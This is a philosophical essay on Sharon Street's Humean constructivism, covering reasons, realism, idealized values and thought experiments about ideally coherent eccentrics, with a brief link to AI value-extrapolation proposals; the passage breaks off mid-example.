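# Street's Humean constructivism, ideally coherent eccentrics, and whether idealized values are shared

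## Reasons, attitudes and idealized values

Humean constructivism is a theory in metaethics, the study of what value judgments are about and what, if anything, makes them true. According to the theory, what a person has reason to do follows from that person's own values together with the facts, and valuing things does not in itself require holding any particular values. Sharon Street, a philosopher at New York University, has developed the theory in a series of papers since 2006. She named it after David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher who held that people use reason to find the means to their ends but not to choose the ends.

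Suppose Anna and Ben each have ten thousand dollars to give away. Anna plans to pay her younger brother's college fees. Ben plans to give his money to a charity that distributes mosquito nets in a country he has never visited, and he thinks Anna ought to do the same. Some of their disagreement rests on factual mistakes. Anna wrongly believes that most aid money disappears before it reaches anybody, and Ben greatly overestimates how many lives his nets will save. Each also holds conflicting views. Anna admires the stranger who once paid for her mother's surgery, yet she thinks it foolish to give money to strangers. Ben says that everyone's interests weigh the same, but he would be appalled by a father who treated his own children that way. If Anna and Ben both learned every relevant fact and resolved every conflict in their own views, would they have to agree about the money?

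They might come to agree, but the description of the case doesn't guarantee it. If they still disagree, it is not obvious that either has made a mistake, or what the mistake would be about.

There are two claims to test. The possibility claim is that some possible agents, perhaps quite unlike any human, would have radically different values even after all this correction. The human divergence claim is that actual people would still differ in ways that matter. A single well-described imaginary agent could establish the possibility claim, but the human divergence claim needs evidence about human beings. Someone could accept the possibility claim and still expect Anna and Ben, who are both human and may share a culture, to end up with similar values.

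Some proposals for aligning AI would have a powerful AI system act on the values people would hold after correction of this sort. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004). If Anna and Ben would still differ after correction, there is no single set of such values to act on, and whoever builds the system has to decide how to handle the difference.

### Reasons and motives

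Street states her theory in terms of reasons, a word with two easily confused uses. A case from Harvard University's *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a course handout on her work, shows the difference. Beth, who has a fatal peanut allergy, is about to eat a bowl of chili that she does not know contains peanuts. Her hunger explains why she picks up the spoon, so it is her motive, or what philosophers call a motivating reason. The peanuts do not explain anything she does, since she is unaware of them, but they count decisively against eating. They are a normative reason, which is a consideration that counts for or against doing or valuing something, whether or not it moves the person. Southwood, in *Constructivism About Reasons*, draws much the same distinction and confines constructivism to normative reasons. From here on, "reason" means normative reason, and mostly reasons for action,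 since constructivists have said much less about reasons for belief.

Many metaethicists assume that all talk of what is good, right, just or virtuous comes down to talk of what people have reason to do. Greif (2025) points out in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* that, on this assumption, anyone who could settle all the facts about reasons would have settled every normative fact. The question about Anna's money then becomes whether she has more reason to help her brother than to buy the nets, and what makes it so.

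### Realism and antirealism

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. In Street's version, the question is whether people value things because the things are valuable, or whether the things are valuable because people value them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* uses this question as a starting point for classifying metaethical views.

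In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) defines normative realism as the view that at least some truths about value are attitude-independent, meaning that they would be true whatever anyone valued or would come to value on reflection. Antirealists think that none are. The attitudes she has in mind include desires, approval and disapproval, considered judgments about what one ought to do, and the unreflective sense that something calls for a response, as when a parent hears a child cry.

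The definition needs some care, because in one sense everybody thinks that moral truths depend on attitudes. Street's example is the judgment that Hitler was morally depraved. This judgment would have been false if Hitler had valued peace and human rights, so its truth depends on what he valued. Realists accept this, but they add that, given what Hitler did value, his depravity does not depend on anyone's stance towards it, including his own.

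Antirealists can agree that a sincere judgment may be false. Suppose a man thinks that someone's belonging to a despised group is a reason to treat that person worse. On the kind of antirealism Street describes, he is wrong if his other values would lead him to give up that judgment in reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting particular judgments and general principles against each other until they fit. But the antirealist denies that there is any truth about value independent of the *whole set* of a person's attitudes, including those the person would have after reflection.

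This way of drawing the line groups some philosophers unexpectedly. Some realists think that facts about value are natural facts, much as water is H2O, while others think that they are irreducibly normative and play no part in causing anything. Peter Railton's best-known paper on the subject is titled "Moral Realism", yet Street counts him as an antirealist because he identifies a person's good with what that person would want to want under full information. David Lewis also counts as an antirealist. He accepted that if people had been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze, then in one good sense of the word those things would have been values.

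The Harvard University handout raises three worries about drawing the line this way. First, a fact that depends on people's attitudes is not obviously any less real for that, so "antirealist" is an odd name for someone who believes in such facts. Second, preference utilitarians hold that people ought to do whatever best satisfies everyone's preferences. On their view, what Ben ought to do always depends on attitudes, which seems to make them antirealists. The reply is that a preference utilitarian is still a realist if she thinks the principle itself would be true whatever anyone valued. Third, attitudes themselves presumably depend on microphysical facts. Truths about value would then depend on those facts too, and antirealism would start to look like the kind of realism on which facts about value are natural facts. One reply in the handout is that antirealism requires only that every truth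 about value have at least one full explanation that includes somebody's attitudes, even if it has another that mentions only physics. On this reading the distinction survives, and an antirealist in Street's sense can believe in many truths about value.

### From principles of justice to reasons in general

The idea that normative truths are in some way built rather than found is old. Southwood traces it to a speech in Plato's *Republic* and then through Hobbes and Kant, and places Street among the heirs of Hobbes. But the word "constructivism" entered moral theory with the political philosopher John Rawls, in his Dewey Lectures of 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), Rawls was worried about political disputes that make no progress, with every party claiming the one true view and accusing the others of being blind to it. He wanted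 a kind of objectivity that people could reach by reasoning together about what to do, with no one claiming special access to the moral truth.

His model was a procedure whose result is right simply because the procedure produced it. If people freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the resulting distribution of money is fair, whoever has it. There is no separate standard of fairness to check it against. Rawls treated principles of justice similarly. In what he called the original position, free and equal citizens choose terms of cooperation without knowing who they are in society or what they care about most. The just principles are the ones they would agree to, and there is no prior fact about justice that their agreement might fail to match.

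This procedure starts from judgments about what matters that it does not itself produce. It treats the parties as free and equal, and they may not tailor the terms to their own talents or religion. T. M. Scanlon's account of right and wrong, on which an act is wrong if any principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it, likewise relies on reasons for rejecting principles and does not construct them. Street calls such views restricted constructivism, since they explain one class of normative truths by starting from others. A realist can easily accept them, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Scanlon himself leans towards realism about these basic reasons.

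Metaethical constructivism extends the approach to all reasons, so it cannot assume any at the start. It replaces Rawls's fair starting point with a person's evaluative standpoint, which is the whole set of that person's judgments about what is valuable and what they have reason to do. Something is a reason for Anna if the judgment that it is one withstands scrutiny in light of her other value judgments and the facts. Kantian constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard believe that some moral requirements would withstand this scrutiny for every possible person, while Street thinks the result depends on the value judgments each person starts with.

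This may no longer be Rawls's method. In restricted constructivism, as the Harvard University handout observes, the starting judgments must be *correct*, since nobody thinks that principles of justice gain authority from being built on false assumptions. Metaethical constructivism starts from whatever judgments the person holds. That is a bigger change than widening the scope from justice to everything, so the success of Rawls's approach in political philosophy lends only limited support to Street's. Rawls later presented his theory of justice as neutral on metaethical questions.

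Street developed her own version over about ten years. The 2006 paper gives an evolutionary argument against realism and includes constructivism only as an example of the alternative. *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008) sets out the theory. *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses imaginary people whose values are bizarre but consistent. In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (2010), Street shifted the emphasis from procedures to the practical standpoint and tried to show that constructivism is a distinct metaethical position. *Coming to Terms with Contingency* (2012) defends the Humean version against the Kantian one. *Objectivity and Truth: You'd Better Rethink It* (2016), whose title answers an essay by Ronald Dworkin, returns to the case against realism.

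### Three neighbouring views

Street's view is most easily confused with simple subjectivism, on which Anna has a reason if she believes she has one. Street rejects this, and Greif identifies two ways in which her theory lets people be wrong about their reasons. They can be mistaken about the facts, like Beth with her chili, or they can make a judgment that their other values rule out. He nevertheless argues that the theory is a form of relativism about individuals and not a new position. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, also calls it subjectivist, since what counts as a reason for a person depends on what that person in fact values. That description seems fair, though the theory does allow for error, and the dispute is over whether it allows for enough.

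Full-information theories, such as Railton's, are closer still. They identify what is good for Anna with what she would want, or want herself to want, if she knew everything relevant. This is a claim about how gaining that knowledge would change her psychologically. Suppose complete knowledge of slaughterhouses, kitchens and the human gut would put a man off food permanently. A theory built on predicted desires has to count this against his eating, unless it adds a condition that excludes the case. A constructivist looks instead at whether anything he values, together with those facts, implies that he should stop. Street's 2006 paper does not draw this contrast very sharply, because it describes the constructivist test in terms of which judgments *would be* among a person's judgments in reflective equilibrium. By 2010 she was treating the two views as separate positions.

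Expressivists start instead from what people are doing when they make value judgments. For Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, someone who calls cruelty wrong is primarily expressing an attitude, such as disapproval or acceptance of a norm, rather than describing something. An expressivist who disapproves of cruelty can disapprove of it even in a world where everybody enjoys it, and so can agree with the realist that it would be wrong there too. Expressivism differs from constructivism in how it treats Ben's claims about Anna. If Ben says that Anna has reason to buy nets, an expressivist will take him to be voicing his own attitude about what to do in her position, and Ben need not withdraw the claim on learning that her values are perfectly consistent. For Street, the claim is true only if it follows from Anna's standpoint, whatever Ben feels about it.

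### What idealizing a set of values involves

All of these views except simple subjectivism and some forms of expressivism give a role to idealized values. For Street, a person's idealized standpoint is their evaluative standpoint with its factual errors and inconsistencies removed. "Idealized" does not mean morally better. No one has to carry out this process either, so Anna's reasons don't depend on whether she ever works through them.

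Correcting the facts is the most straightforward part. Once Anna learns that the nets do arrive, she no longer has any basis for judging that sending money abroad is pointless. Her deeper values have not changed, but she may now give Ben's charity a hundred dollars and her brother the rest.

Removing inconsistency can change deeper values. Anna cannot consistently admire the stranger who paid for the surgery and think all such giving foolish, but consistency alone does not settle which attitude she should drop. She could become more generous, or she could decide that the stranger was a fool, even though her family owes the stranger a great deal. Either change would make her views consistent, so an account of idealization needs something more, such as a rule that the values she holds most strongly take priority.

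A metaethical constructivist can't secure agreement by adding richer conditions to the idealization. If idealizing Anna included making her impartial, she and Ben would probably agree, but only because someone had put Ben's answer into the procedure. The conditions therefore have to stay formal, limited to things like consistency and coherence. Greif gives the example of a rule on which kind and compassionate values generate reasons while violent ones do not. Such a rule would be an independent normative truth, and metaethical constructivists deny that there are any.

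It is harder to say whether idealization should include imagination. Bernard Williams, whose work on reasons influenced Street, included it in sound deliberation. One clear reason to do so is that a person can know that malaria kills children without really grasping what that is like for a family. Suppose Anna spends a week on a malaria ward and comes home determined to send all the money to Ben's charity. She may have come to see something that her own values had always required her to take into account. Or she may have acquired a new value, in which case she now agrees with Ben from a different standpoint than the one that was to be idealized.

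## How a person's own values settle what is true for them

Whether Anna learned something on the malaria ward or simply changed depends on what her values committed her to before she went. Street's definition of a reason offers a way to work that out. In *Constructivism about Reasons* she holds that X is a reason for agent A to do Y if the judgment that it is one "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of A's other judgments about reasons" (quoted in Guardo), and for her this is what being a reason consists in.

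On this view, A's standpoint settles A's reasons, whoever is speaking. Greif contrasts it with speaker relativism, on which the speaker's values set the standard. If speaker relativism were right, Ben could truly say that Anna has reason to buy nets, Anna could truly say that she has none, and they would not contradict each other. On Street's definition, at most one of them is right.

Greif also retells Street's simplest illustration. One creature values only its own survival, and another values only its own death. Each comes across a poisonous plant. Even though neither knows about the poison, the first has a reason to leave the plant alone and the second has a reason to eat it. But neither creature is right or wrong to have the value it has, since it has no other value to check it against. Anna has many values, so she can be wrong about any one of them in light of the rest.

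The definition looks circular because the word "reason" appears on both sides. John Danaher (2010), in *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)*, worries that it explains nothing. As he reconstructs Street's answer, she takes the experience of valuing something as basic and adds an account of how one value judgment commits a person to others. He finds this unsatisfying and would like an evolutionary account of where valuing came from. The circularity matters less if the definition is meant to separate a person's true judgments about reasons from the false ones, rather than to teach the word "reason" to someone who lacks the concept. The definition then depends almost entirely on the account of how one judgment commits a person to another.

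### Valuing and desiring

To value something, in Street's sense, is to judge that it is valuable or that one has reason to promote it, which is different from wanting it. Danaher retells Street's example of a man whose doctor tells him he will die unless a surgeon removes his diseased leg. The man could still want both to live and to keep his leg after the doctor had explained everything, and he would find this painful without being confused.

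Now suppose he judges that he has conclusive reason to go on living, meaning reason enough to settle the matter. He understands that the amputation is the only way to survive, yet he says he has no reason to have it. It is then hard to believe that he meant what he said about living. Street does not have to deny that the man has *some* reason to keep the leg. But the man can't keep his judgment about living while seeing no reason at all for the operation.

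Danaher suspects that the contrast depends on a narrow idea of desire, since Street seems to have passing conscious whims in mind. Michael Smith and others use a broader idea, under which a settled desire to live would look much like a judgment of value. That may be so, but Street could then say that she means settled desires. She needs attitudes that, unlike whims, commit a person to something.

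Selim Berker (2014) notes in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?* that Street's definition of antirealism also covers desires. Her own theory, however, uses only judgments about reasons, so a craving gives someone a reason only if that person's value judgments imply that it does.

In his Harvard University handout, Berker questions Street's claim that these judgments are not beliefs. Street makes the claim because the judgments motivate people by their nature and ordinary beliefs don't. But if they are not beliefs at all, then either nobody knows anything about what is valuable, or people can know things they don't believe. Berker suggests that she call them an unusual kind of belief.

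### The only way to Rome

In Street's main example of one judgment committing a person to another, a woman judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, and the only way to do so is by plane. The argument that she has a reason to board a plane has four steps.

1. Suppose she knows that a plane is the only way. She cannot, with all of this clearly in mind, judge that she has no reason at all to board one. If she says so, Street does not accuse her of choosing badly. Street thinks she has not really made the judgment about Rome, just as someone with no children is not really a parent.
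2. Suppose instead that she doesn't know, perhaps because she believes in a fast train that does not exist. In a passage that *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* quotes, Street says that in judging that you have reason to do something you are also judging that you have reason to take the means to it, "whatever those may be". So by her own lights the woman has a reason to board a plane, although the thought has never crossed her mind.
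3. What someone has reason to do by her own lights is what withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her judgments.
4. By Street's definition, then, she has a reason to board a plane.

The second step brings in facts that the person may never learn. Without it, Beth would have no reason to avoid the chili until she learned about the peanuts. This is also why an idealized standpoint can differ so much from the one a person would describe if asked. Anna's concern for her brother commits her to whatever his welfare in fact requires, and she may be wrong about what that is.

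This argument gives the traveller *a* reason to fly, which something else might outweigh. It says nothing yet about what she should do overall.

### Beth's chili and the ranking of values

The rule cannot be strengthened so that a conclusive reason for an end always gives a conclusive reason for the necessary means, as Beth's case shows. She judges that she has conclusive reason to eat the bowl of chili in front of her. She also judges that she has conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life, which she can do only by not eating the chili, because it contains peanuts. The stronger rule would give her conclusive reason both to eat the chili and not to eat it. The original rule avoids this problem, because she can have a reason to eat and a reason not to, but it does not determine which reason outweighs the other.

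Street solves this by adding a condition. A person has conclusive reason to take the necessary means to an end as long as doing so does not conflict with anything she *more deeply* judges she has reason to do. A judgment is deeper the more strongly she holds it and the closer it lies to the centre of her whole web of judgments. For any roughly ordinary person, the judgment about a long life connects with many others, about children, work, friends and plans, while the judgment about the chili connects with very little. So Beth has conclusive reason not to eat the chili, although she doesn't know this and is about to eat it.

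People's views about how to trade one value against another can also settle a conflict. Greif quotes Street on Alex, who enjoys smoking and wants to be healthy when he is old. Alex has some idea of how much future health is worth giving up for present pleasure, but that judgment can also fail the test. If he cares about finishing projects in his seventies that will require good health, he may be giving his health less weight than his own values require. Danaher reports that Street accepts that some conflicts may have no deeper value to settle them, but thinks that many apparent dilemmas come from not knowing enough.

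The ranking also affects Street's definition, because Beth's judgment about her life wins partly through its own strength. As the Harvard University handout points out, Street can therefore no longer test a judgment only against the person's *other* judgments. She also has to count the strength and position of the judgment she is testing.

### Laura's tuna

In *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, Hopster (2017) gives an example of how, on this theory, people can be wrong about their reasons. A diner called Laura sees bluefin tuna on a menu and takes that as a reason to order it, not knowing that the species is endangered. When she finds out, she readily agrees that she had reason not to order it, so her original judgment was wrong by her own standards. Like Beth, she made a mistake of fact.

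In another version, Laura knows that the tuna is endangered and believes that nobody should order endangered species, but she doesn't connect the two thoughts while reading the menu. She has all the information she needs, so her mistake is one of coherence, and she would correct it by thinking harder.

The fact about the species gives Laura a reason to give up the dish only because she already cares about species dying out. On Street's view, a diner with no such concern, and no other value that implied it, could learn the same fact and order the tuna without making a mistake. So when people disagree about eating tuna, learning more marine biology will bring them to agree only if their values already give the biology the same significance.

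Hopster also makes factual correction depend on Laura's values by assuming that she cares about being well informed. Street's Rome case does not seem to need this assumption. A father might love his daughter but be unable to bear reading about her illness. The reasoning in the Rome case implies that he has a reason to give her the only drug that works, simply because he judges that he has reason to make her well. If facts counted only for people who value knowing them, it would be less clear that he had this reason.

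Hopster adds failures of imagination to the list. Laura's parents regularly ordered tuna, and it has never occurred to her that the fish's being bluefin might count against ordering it. If she values being the sort of person who considers such possibilities, she was already mistaken before she considered this one. The same approach would imply that Anna learned something about her own standpoint during her week on the ward if she already thought she should try to imagine what her choices mean for strangers. If nothing she valued called for that, she would instead have acquired a new value.

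Greif doubts that the theory can account for all these errors. Suppose Alex hears the whole argument about his seventies, says "To hell with it!" and goes on smoking. He may be underestimating how much his health matters to him. Or he may have stopped caring about his seventies, in which case he makes no mistake, because his standpoint has changed. Greif sees no way for a constructivist to tell these cases apart. The objection doesn't apply to mistakes of fact, but Greif concludes from it that constructivists cannot claim that anyone ever misjudges the weight of their own values.

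The conclusion is too strong. If Alex has really stopped caring about his later life, his other choices should show it. He might stop paying into his pension, or abandon the book he was going to write when he retired. If he keeps up the pension and the notes for the book, and disregards his later life only when he smokes, the better explanation is that he is misjudging what he cares about. Some people's behaviour will fit both descriptions, and for some perhaps neither is quite true, but no longer caring about something is still different from misjudging whether one cares about it.

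### Whether the theory is purely formal

Street says her account is descriptive and relies only on intuitions about what is recognizably a case of valuing, not on any view about what people have reason to do. In a Harvard University handout, Berker argues that she needs more than these intuitions. To support this, Berker reruns the Rome case with one change, so that the judgment is about somebody else.

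Suppose Ben judges that Anna has conclusive reason to save as many lives as she can with her ten thousand dollars, and she can do this only by buying nets. Ben can't keep all this in mind and still judge that Anna has no reason to buy nets. The judgment that she has a reason to buy them therefore withstands scrutiny from Ben's standpoint. As with the traveller, this follows from what it is to make a judgment. But it does not follow that Anna *has* a reason to buy nets, and Street would agree that it doesn't.

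So the nature of judgment does not by itself justify the step from "this follows by her lights" to "this is true". The step looks harmless in the traveller's case because it is natural to think that people's own judgments have a special authority over their own reasons. That may well be correct, and Berker does not deny it. But he argues that it is a substantive view about reasons, which people could reject without misunderstanding what valuing is.

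Street could reply that she never tried to derive this step from the concept of judgment. Her definition supplies it, and she says only that the defining half of the definition contains no normative assumptions. But then someone has to argue that the definition is true. Her case against realism is meant to be part of that argument, and a reader who accepts it may accept the definition too. Even then, her theory of reasons would not follow from the concept of valuing alone.

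A bolder reply is that the definition is itself a normative truth and that it too holds because of what people value. Berker finds signs of this reply in several of Street's papers. It leads to a regress in which Anna has a reason because of her attitudes, the fact that her attitudes give her the reason also holds because of her attitudes, and so on without end. Hussain (2012), in *A Problem for Ambitious Metanormative Constructivism*, calls this kind of position "constructivism all the way down". He thinks it would take some work to show that the regress is vicious. Berker adds that a finite stock of attitudes could support the whole series, since the same attitudes can appear at every stage. If Street gave this reply, she would still have to show that her theory follows even from the standpoint of a convinced realist, who judges that some things matter whatever anybody thinks.

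Berker similarly complains that the concept of valuing does not seem to require that deeper values take priority, or that strength and centrality are the right measures of depth. Greif argues for this using Street's own standard, by which a rule belongs to valuing itself only if someone who breaks it is no longer valuing anything. Suppose a man cares more about his health than about cigarettes, but starts from the cigarettes and reasons that he may as well die young. He is reasoning badly, but he is still valuing something. And if breaking the rule did mean that he had stopped valuing, nobody could underestimate their own values, and Street wants to allow that people can.

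Street anticipates this objection. She replies that Beth's deepest values take priority because the question is about Beth's reasons, and Beth is in an important sense to be identified with the values she holds most strongly and centrally. This priority, she says, does not express any view about what is worth caring about. Berker answers that this still assumes that who Beth is determines what she has reason to do.

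Berker seems right about that, and the identification is not obvious either. Greif describes a closeted lesbian whose sexuality matters to her more than anything else, while her religion, her moral views and her fear of rejection all conflict with it and support one another. Her sexuality ranks highest by strength, but the rest may rank higher by centrality, so Street's two measures can give different answers about which values are deepest. Asking which values she should be identified with doesn't help much. Many people would say she is most herself in the part of her life she hides, but they would be relying on a view about what matters in a self, and her pastor might hold a different one.

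Danaher discusses a surgeon who has spent his life learning to heal people. Someone offers him a large sum to botch an operation, with almost no risk of getting caught. Refusing fits nearly everything the surgeon has ever valued, but he might see the bribe as a chance to become a different sort of person. Danaher's only reply is that such a thorough change counts against taking the bribe, and he admits he isn't sure what else a constructivist could add.

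Still, a rule can be formal in two senses. It can follow from the concept of valuing, which the ranking by depth does not, or it can favour no particular values, which is true of the ranking. The ranking protects the deepest commitments of a nurse and would do the same for those of a coherent Caligula. Berker himself allows that an intuition about how values determine what people ought to do is not itself a value. The ranking therefore does not build agreement between people into the idealization, though a different ranking would give the same person different idealized values.

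### What "ought" would have to mean

In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* Street formulates the theory as the view that a normative claim is true if it is entailed from within the practical point of view. Sankaran (2014), in *Two Essays on Constructivism*, argues that she must provide a semantic theory, an account of what normative sentences mean. Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, try to provide one, beginning with the argument that the claims Street is interested in do not follow from the point of view she has in mind.

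Their example, taken from Street, is a woman who cares above all about counting blades of grass. Street thinks it follows from this woman's point of view that she has reason to buy a calculator. But the woman herself would start with a plan to count the grass and a belief that a calculator would help, and conclude with a plan to buy one. She is thinking about grass and calculators, not about herself or her reasons, so she does not conclude that she *has reason* to buy one.

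Street suggests another route in a footnote about a stamp collector. By the nature of valuing, anyone with a suitable love of stamps has reason to add to his collection. The collector loves stamps in this way, so he has reason to add to his. Schwartz and Velasco accept that such an argument might work, but it is an ordinary theoretical argument with a fact about the collector as a premise. A bystander who finds stamps tedious could also make it. They think this loses the constructivist idea that reasons come from practical deliberation.

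Their own proposal is that what follows from a standpoint is a plan, and that an "ought" sentence reports that it follows. Let *V* be the set of a person's plans and beliefs. Then:

> A ought to do Y if and only if A does Y in every possible world where all the beliefs in *V* are true and A carries out all the plans in *V*.

The grass-counter plans to count the grass, and she believes that she needs a calculator to do it and that she can buy one. In every world where those beliefs are true and she counts the grass, she buys a calculator. So she ought to buy one, whether or not she realizes it.

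Taken strictly, this definition allows for mistakes of coherence but not for mistakes of fact, which Street also wanted to allow. Beth believes that the chili is harmless, and the definition covers only worlds where her beliefs are true. The chili has no peanuts in those worlds, so if she plans to eat it, she ought to. Replacing her false beliefs with the facts would make mistakes of fact possible again, but then there is no world in which she both finishes the chili and lives to ninety. If there are no such worlds, any claim about what she does in all of them is trivially true, so the definition implies that she ought to eat the chili, ought not to eat it, and ought to do every other thing as well.

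Schwartz and Velasco have a looser version for everyday cases, in which plans and beliefs rarely force a single course of action. Someone who wants to get to Amarillo, for example, could drive, take a bus, hitchhike or walk. Schwartz and Velasco suppose that people deliberate by roughly ranking their options by how well they satisfy their values, and say that a person ought to do something if it is part of every top-ranked option. If driving ranks highest, the traveller ought to drive. If driving and the bus tie for first, she ought to take one or the other, but neither in particular. The same method could settle Beth's case by ranking a long life above a bowl of chili. But Schwartz and Velasco say only that the ranking is independent of the values it ranks, not exactly what it is, so Berker's question about what justifies ranking by depth applies here too.

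They define "has reason" more weakly. A has a reason to do Y if doing Y makes something that A values more likely. Walking north slightly raises the chance of reaching Amarillo, so there is a reason to walk, even if it would be silly. This definition has some odd results. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* discusses an example from John Broome, in which someone wants to stop feeling hungry and could do it by eating lunch or by killing herself. On this definition, she has a reason to kill herself. Defenders of such principles usually say that the reason exists but is so weak that mentioning it would be misleading. That reply is reasonable for bad ways of getting to Amarillo, but it is less convincing here because she may sincerely judge that she has no such reason at all.

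Schwartz and Velasco do better against another charge of smuggling. R. Jay Wallace asks why the rule about means and ends has authority over anyone. If the rule comes from a person's values, then what follows from those values will vary with them in the wrong way. If it is an unexplained normative truth, constructivism has an exception. If it is not normative at all, it is unclear why anyone should obey it. Schwartz and Velasco accept that the rule is not normative and compare practical reasoning with logic. In a story by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but demands a further premise saying that the conclusion follows, then another for that one, without end. They conclude that people can reason correctly without first accepting a rule that requires it. A traveller who ought to head north and doesn't has violated that norm, and they see no need for a second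 norm about obeying the rules of reasoning.

This deals with Wallace's question but not Berker's. If "ought" means "her attitudes entail it", then the step from what follows by Anna's lights to what Anna ought to do is true by definition, and the dispute is then about whether the definition captures what people mean. Schwartz and Velasco say that they have not defended constructivism against its rivals. On their semantics, Ben could agree that Anna ought to pay her brother's fees, since her attitudes entail it, and still try to talk her into buying nets. A realist would say that Ben had not yet conceded anything about what she ought to do.

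## Ideally coherent eccentrics and how to imagine them

Anna and Ben both want to help people, so it is easy to accept that each has whatever reasons their own values imply. Philosophers have also tested the theory on much stranger people. Street uses the phrase "ideally coherent eccentric" for an imagined agent whose values are bizarre or monstrous but who holds them with perfect consistency and full knowledge of the facts.

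### Four eccentrics

The most notorious ideally coherent eccentric is named after the Roman emperor Caligula. His overriding aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. Hopster credits the case to a 1999 article by the expressivist Allan Gibbard on Korsgaard's Kantian lectures. That date is probably right, since Hopster cites Gibbard's 1990 book for a different point.

Derek Parfit (1984) imagined a man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. The case appears in *Reasons and Persons*, in an argument against the view that people always have most reason to do whatever would best fulfil their present desires. On that view no desire is irrational, so it could be rational to do anything at all. Parfit thought some desires are irrational, and his Tuesday man is the most famous proposed example of someone who has them.

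The grass-counter comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He is an intelligent man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems, and his one pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns. Rawls thought anyone who met him would first look for another explanation, perhaps that he was neurotic and counted grass to avoid other people. But if it really was his nature to enjoy this and nothing else, Rawls accepted that counting grass was what was good for him. The woman with the calculator is Street's version of this man.

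The hand-clasper thinks that clasping his hands at regular intervals is worthwhile for its own sake. The example appears to be based on "Moral Beliefs", a paper from the late 1950s in which Philippa Foot doubted that anyone could intelligibly call clasping one's hands three times in an hour a good action.

Parfit and Foot wanted their examples to count against views like Street's. Street accepts the examples but denies that they count against her view. A basic value is one that a person holds for its own sake, not because another value supports it. Street claims that an agent could hold any basic value, however repellent, while knowing all the facts and being fully consistent.

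Four cases can't establish a claim about every basic value, but there is a general argument for it. Gibbard (2007), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, takes a version from G. E. Moore. Two people could agree on all the facts of empirical science and still disagree about whether pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake. The one who is wrong need not be ignorant of any natural fact, confused about the concepts, or illogical. If that is right, correcting these faults will not always remove a basic disagreement about what to value. As an expressivist, Gibbard can still call one of the two wrong.

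Strictly, "any basic value" is too strong. A man might care above all about pleasing Zeus, and once he had the facts, he would know there was no Zeus to please. Someone else might value being inconsistent. But the possibility claim, that some possible agents would have radically different idealized values, can be true even if some basic values would not survive correction.

### The man who ignores Tuesdays

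Parfit imagines a man who cares equally about his pleasures and pains on every future day except Tuesdays, to which he is indifferent. Offered a mild operation next Wednesday or an agonizing one next Tuesday, he chooses the agonizing one. He knows how much it will hurt and that he will be the one in pain. Parfit (1995), in an interview with the magazine *Cogito*, called this a purely imaginary attitude to time and compared it with a real one, the tendency to care less about pain that is further in the future.

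Nearly everyone who hears about this man thinks he is irrational, but it is hard to say why. An obvious argument is that a pain hurts just as much whenever it occurs. Parfit, in *Rationality and Time*, considers this argument against a less peculiar character called Proximus, who prefers a much worse pain later to a mild one soon. Proximus has the facts, thinks clearly and does not wish he were different. Parfit calls the argument excellent but points out that a purely self-interested person can't use it against Proximus, because a pain also hurts just as much when it is somebody else's, and the self-interested person cares a great deal about whose it is.

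Parfit also describes a patient who wakes up in hospital with no memory of the last few hours. Either he had ten hours of surgery without an anaesthetic yesterday, or he will have one hour of it later today. Most people in his position would hope they had the ten hours yesterday, and most would not think this hope irrational. So people already care about when a pain happens as well as how bad it is. Lowry and Peterson (2011) argue in *Pure Time Preference* that it is not always irrational to prefer one time to another merely because of when it comes.

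The Tuesday man seems crazy, then, because he has picked Tuesdays. This is an objection to his values, and nobody has yet found a contradiction in them. Street responds by asking what the man would really be like. Her 2009 paper gives two answers, which Richard Chappell sets out in his reply, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009).

On one reading, the man's preferences change at midnight. Parfit first described him this way in *Reasons and Persons*, where the man cares about his pains in the normal way while a Tuesday lasts. On Monday he books the agonizing operation, and on Tuesday morning he is horrified and tries to cancel it. If he is well informed, he expects this, so on Monday he also pays in advance, gives his car keys to a friend and tells the hospital to ignore anything he says on Tuesday. His Tuesday self, who is equally well informed, looks for a way around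 these precautions. Street describes the earlier and later selves as effectively at war.

With the details filled in, the man looks less like one person reasoning badly. Chappell says it is almost as if a new agent took over the body every Tuesday. Many people would still object to what happens on Monday, but their objection may now be a moral one, that the Monday self is being cruel to someone who can't defend himself. This reading helps Street by making it unclear what the original intuition was about, but it hardly shows that the man is reasonable.

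On the other reading, he stays indifferent during the Tuesday itself. Street calls this man Indy. Perhaps because of some strange evolutionary history, Indy feels pain without minding it every seventh day, which happens to be Tuesday, much as a Buddhist monk might calmly walk over hot coals. An operation he wouldn't mind on Tuesday would make him scream on Wednesday. When he asks for a Tuesday appointment, he is doing much the same thing as other people who ask for an anaesthetic, so he hardly seems irrational any more.

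### Chappell's third reading

Chappell thinks it disappears because Street has changed the example. Suppose someone locks Indy in a dungeon with no calendar. One day he notices that he has stopped minding his pains, and he works out that it must be Tuesday. His indifference comes before his belief about the date, so he has no special attitude to Tuesdays as such. He has the ordinary preference for feeling pain when it won't make him suffer, which in his case means on Tuesdays.

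To test the attitude Parfit had in mind, Chappell says, everything except the date has to stay the same. His own version of the man has a uniform psychology all week, and his preferences refer to Tuesday under that description. If he wrongly believes that it is some other day, a pain on Tuesday will feel as terrible to him as it would on a Wednesday. Chappell then offers a choice between two sessions in a machine that produces experiences:

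1. On Tuesday, the machine gives the man an experience of intense suffering. The operators can convince him that it is Wednesday, so that he doesn't detach himself from the pain.
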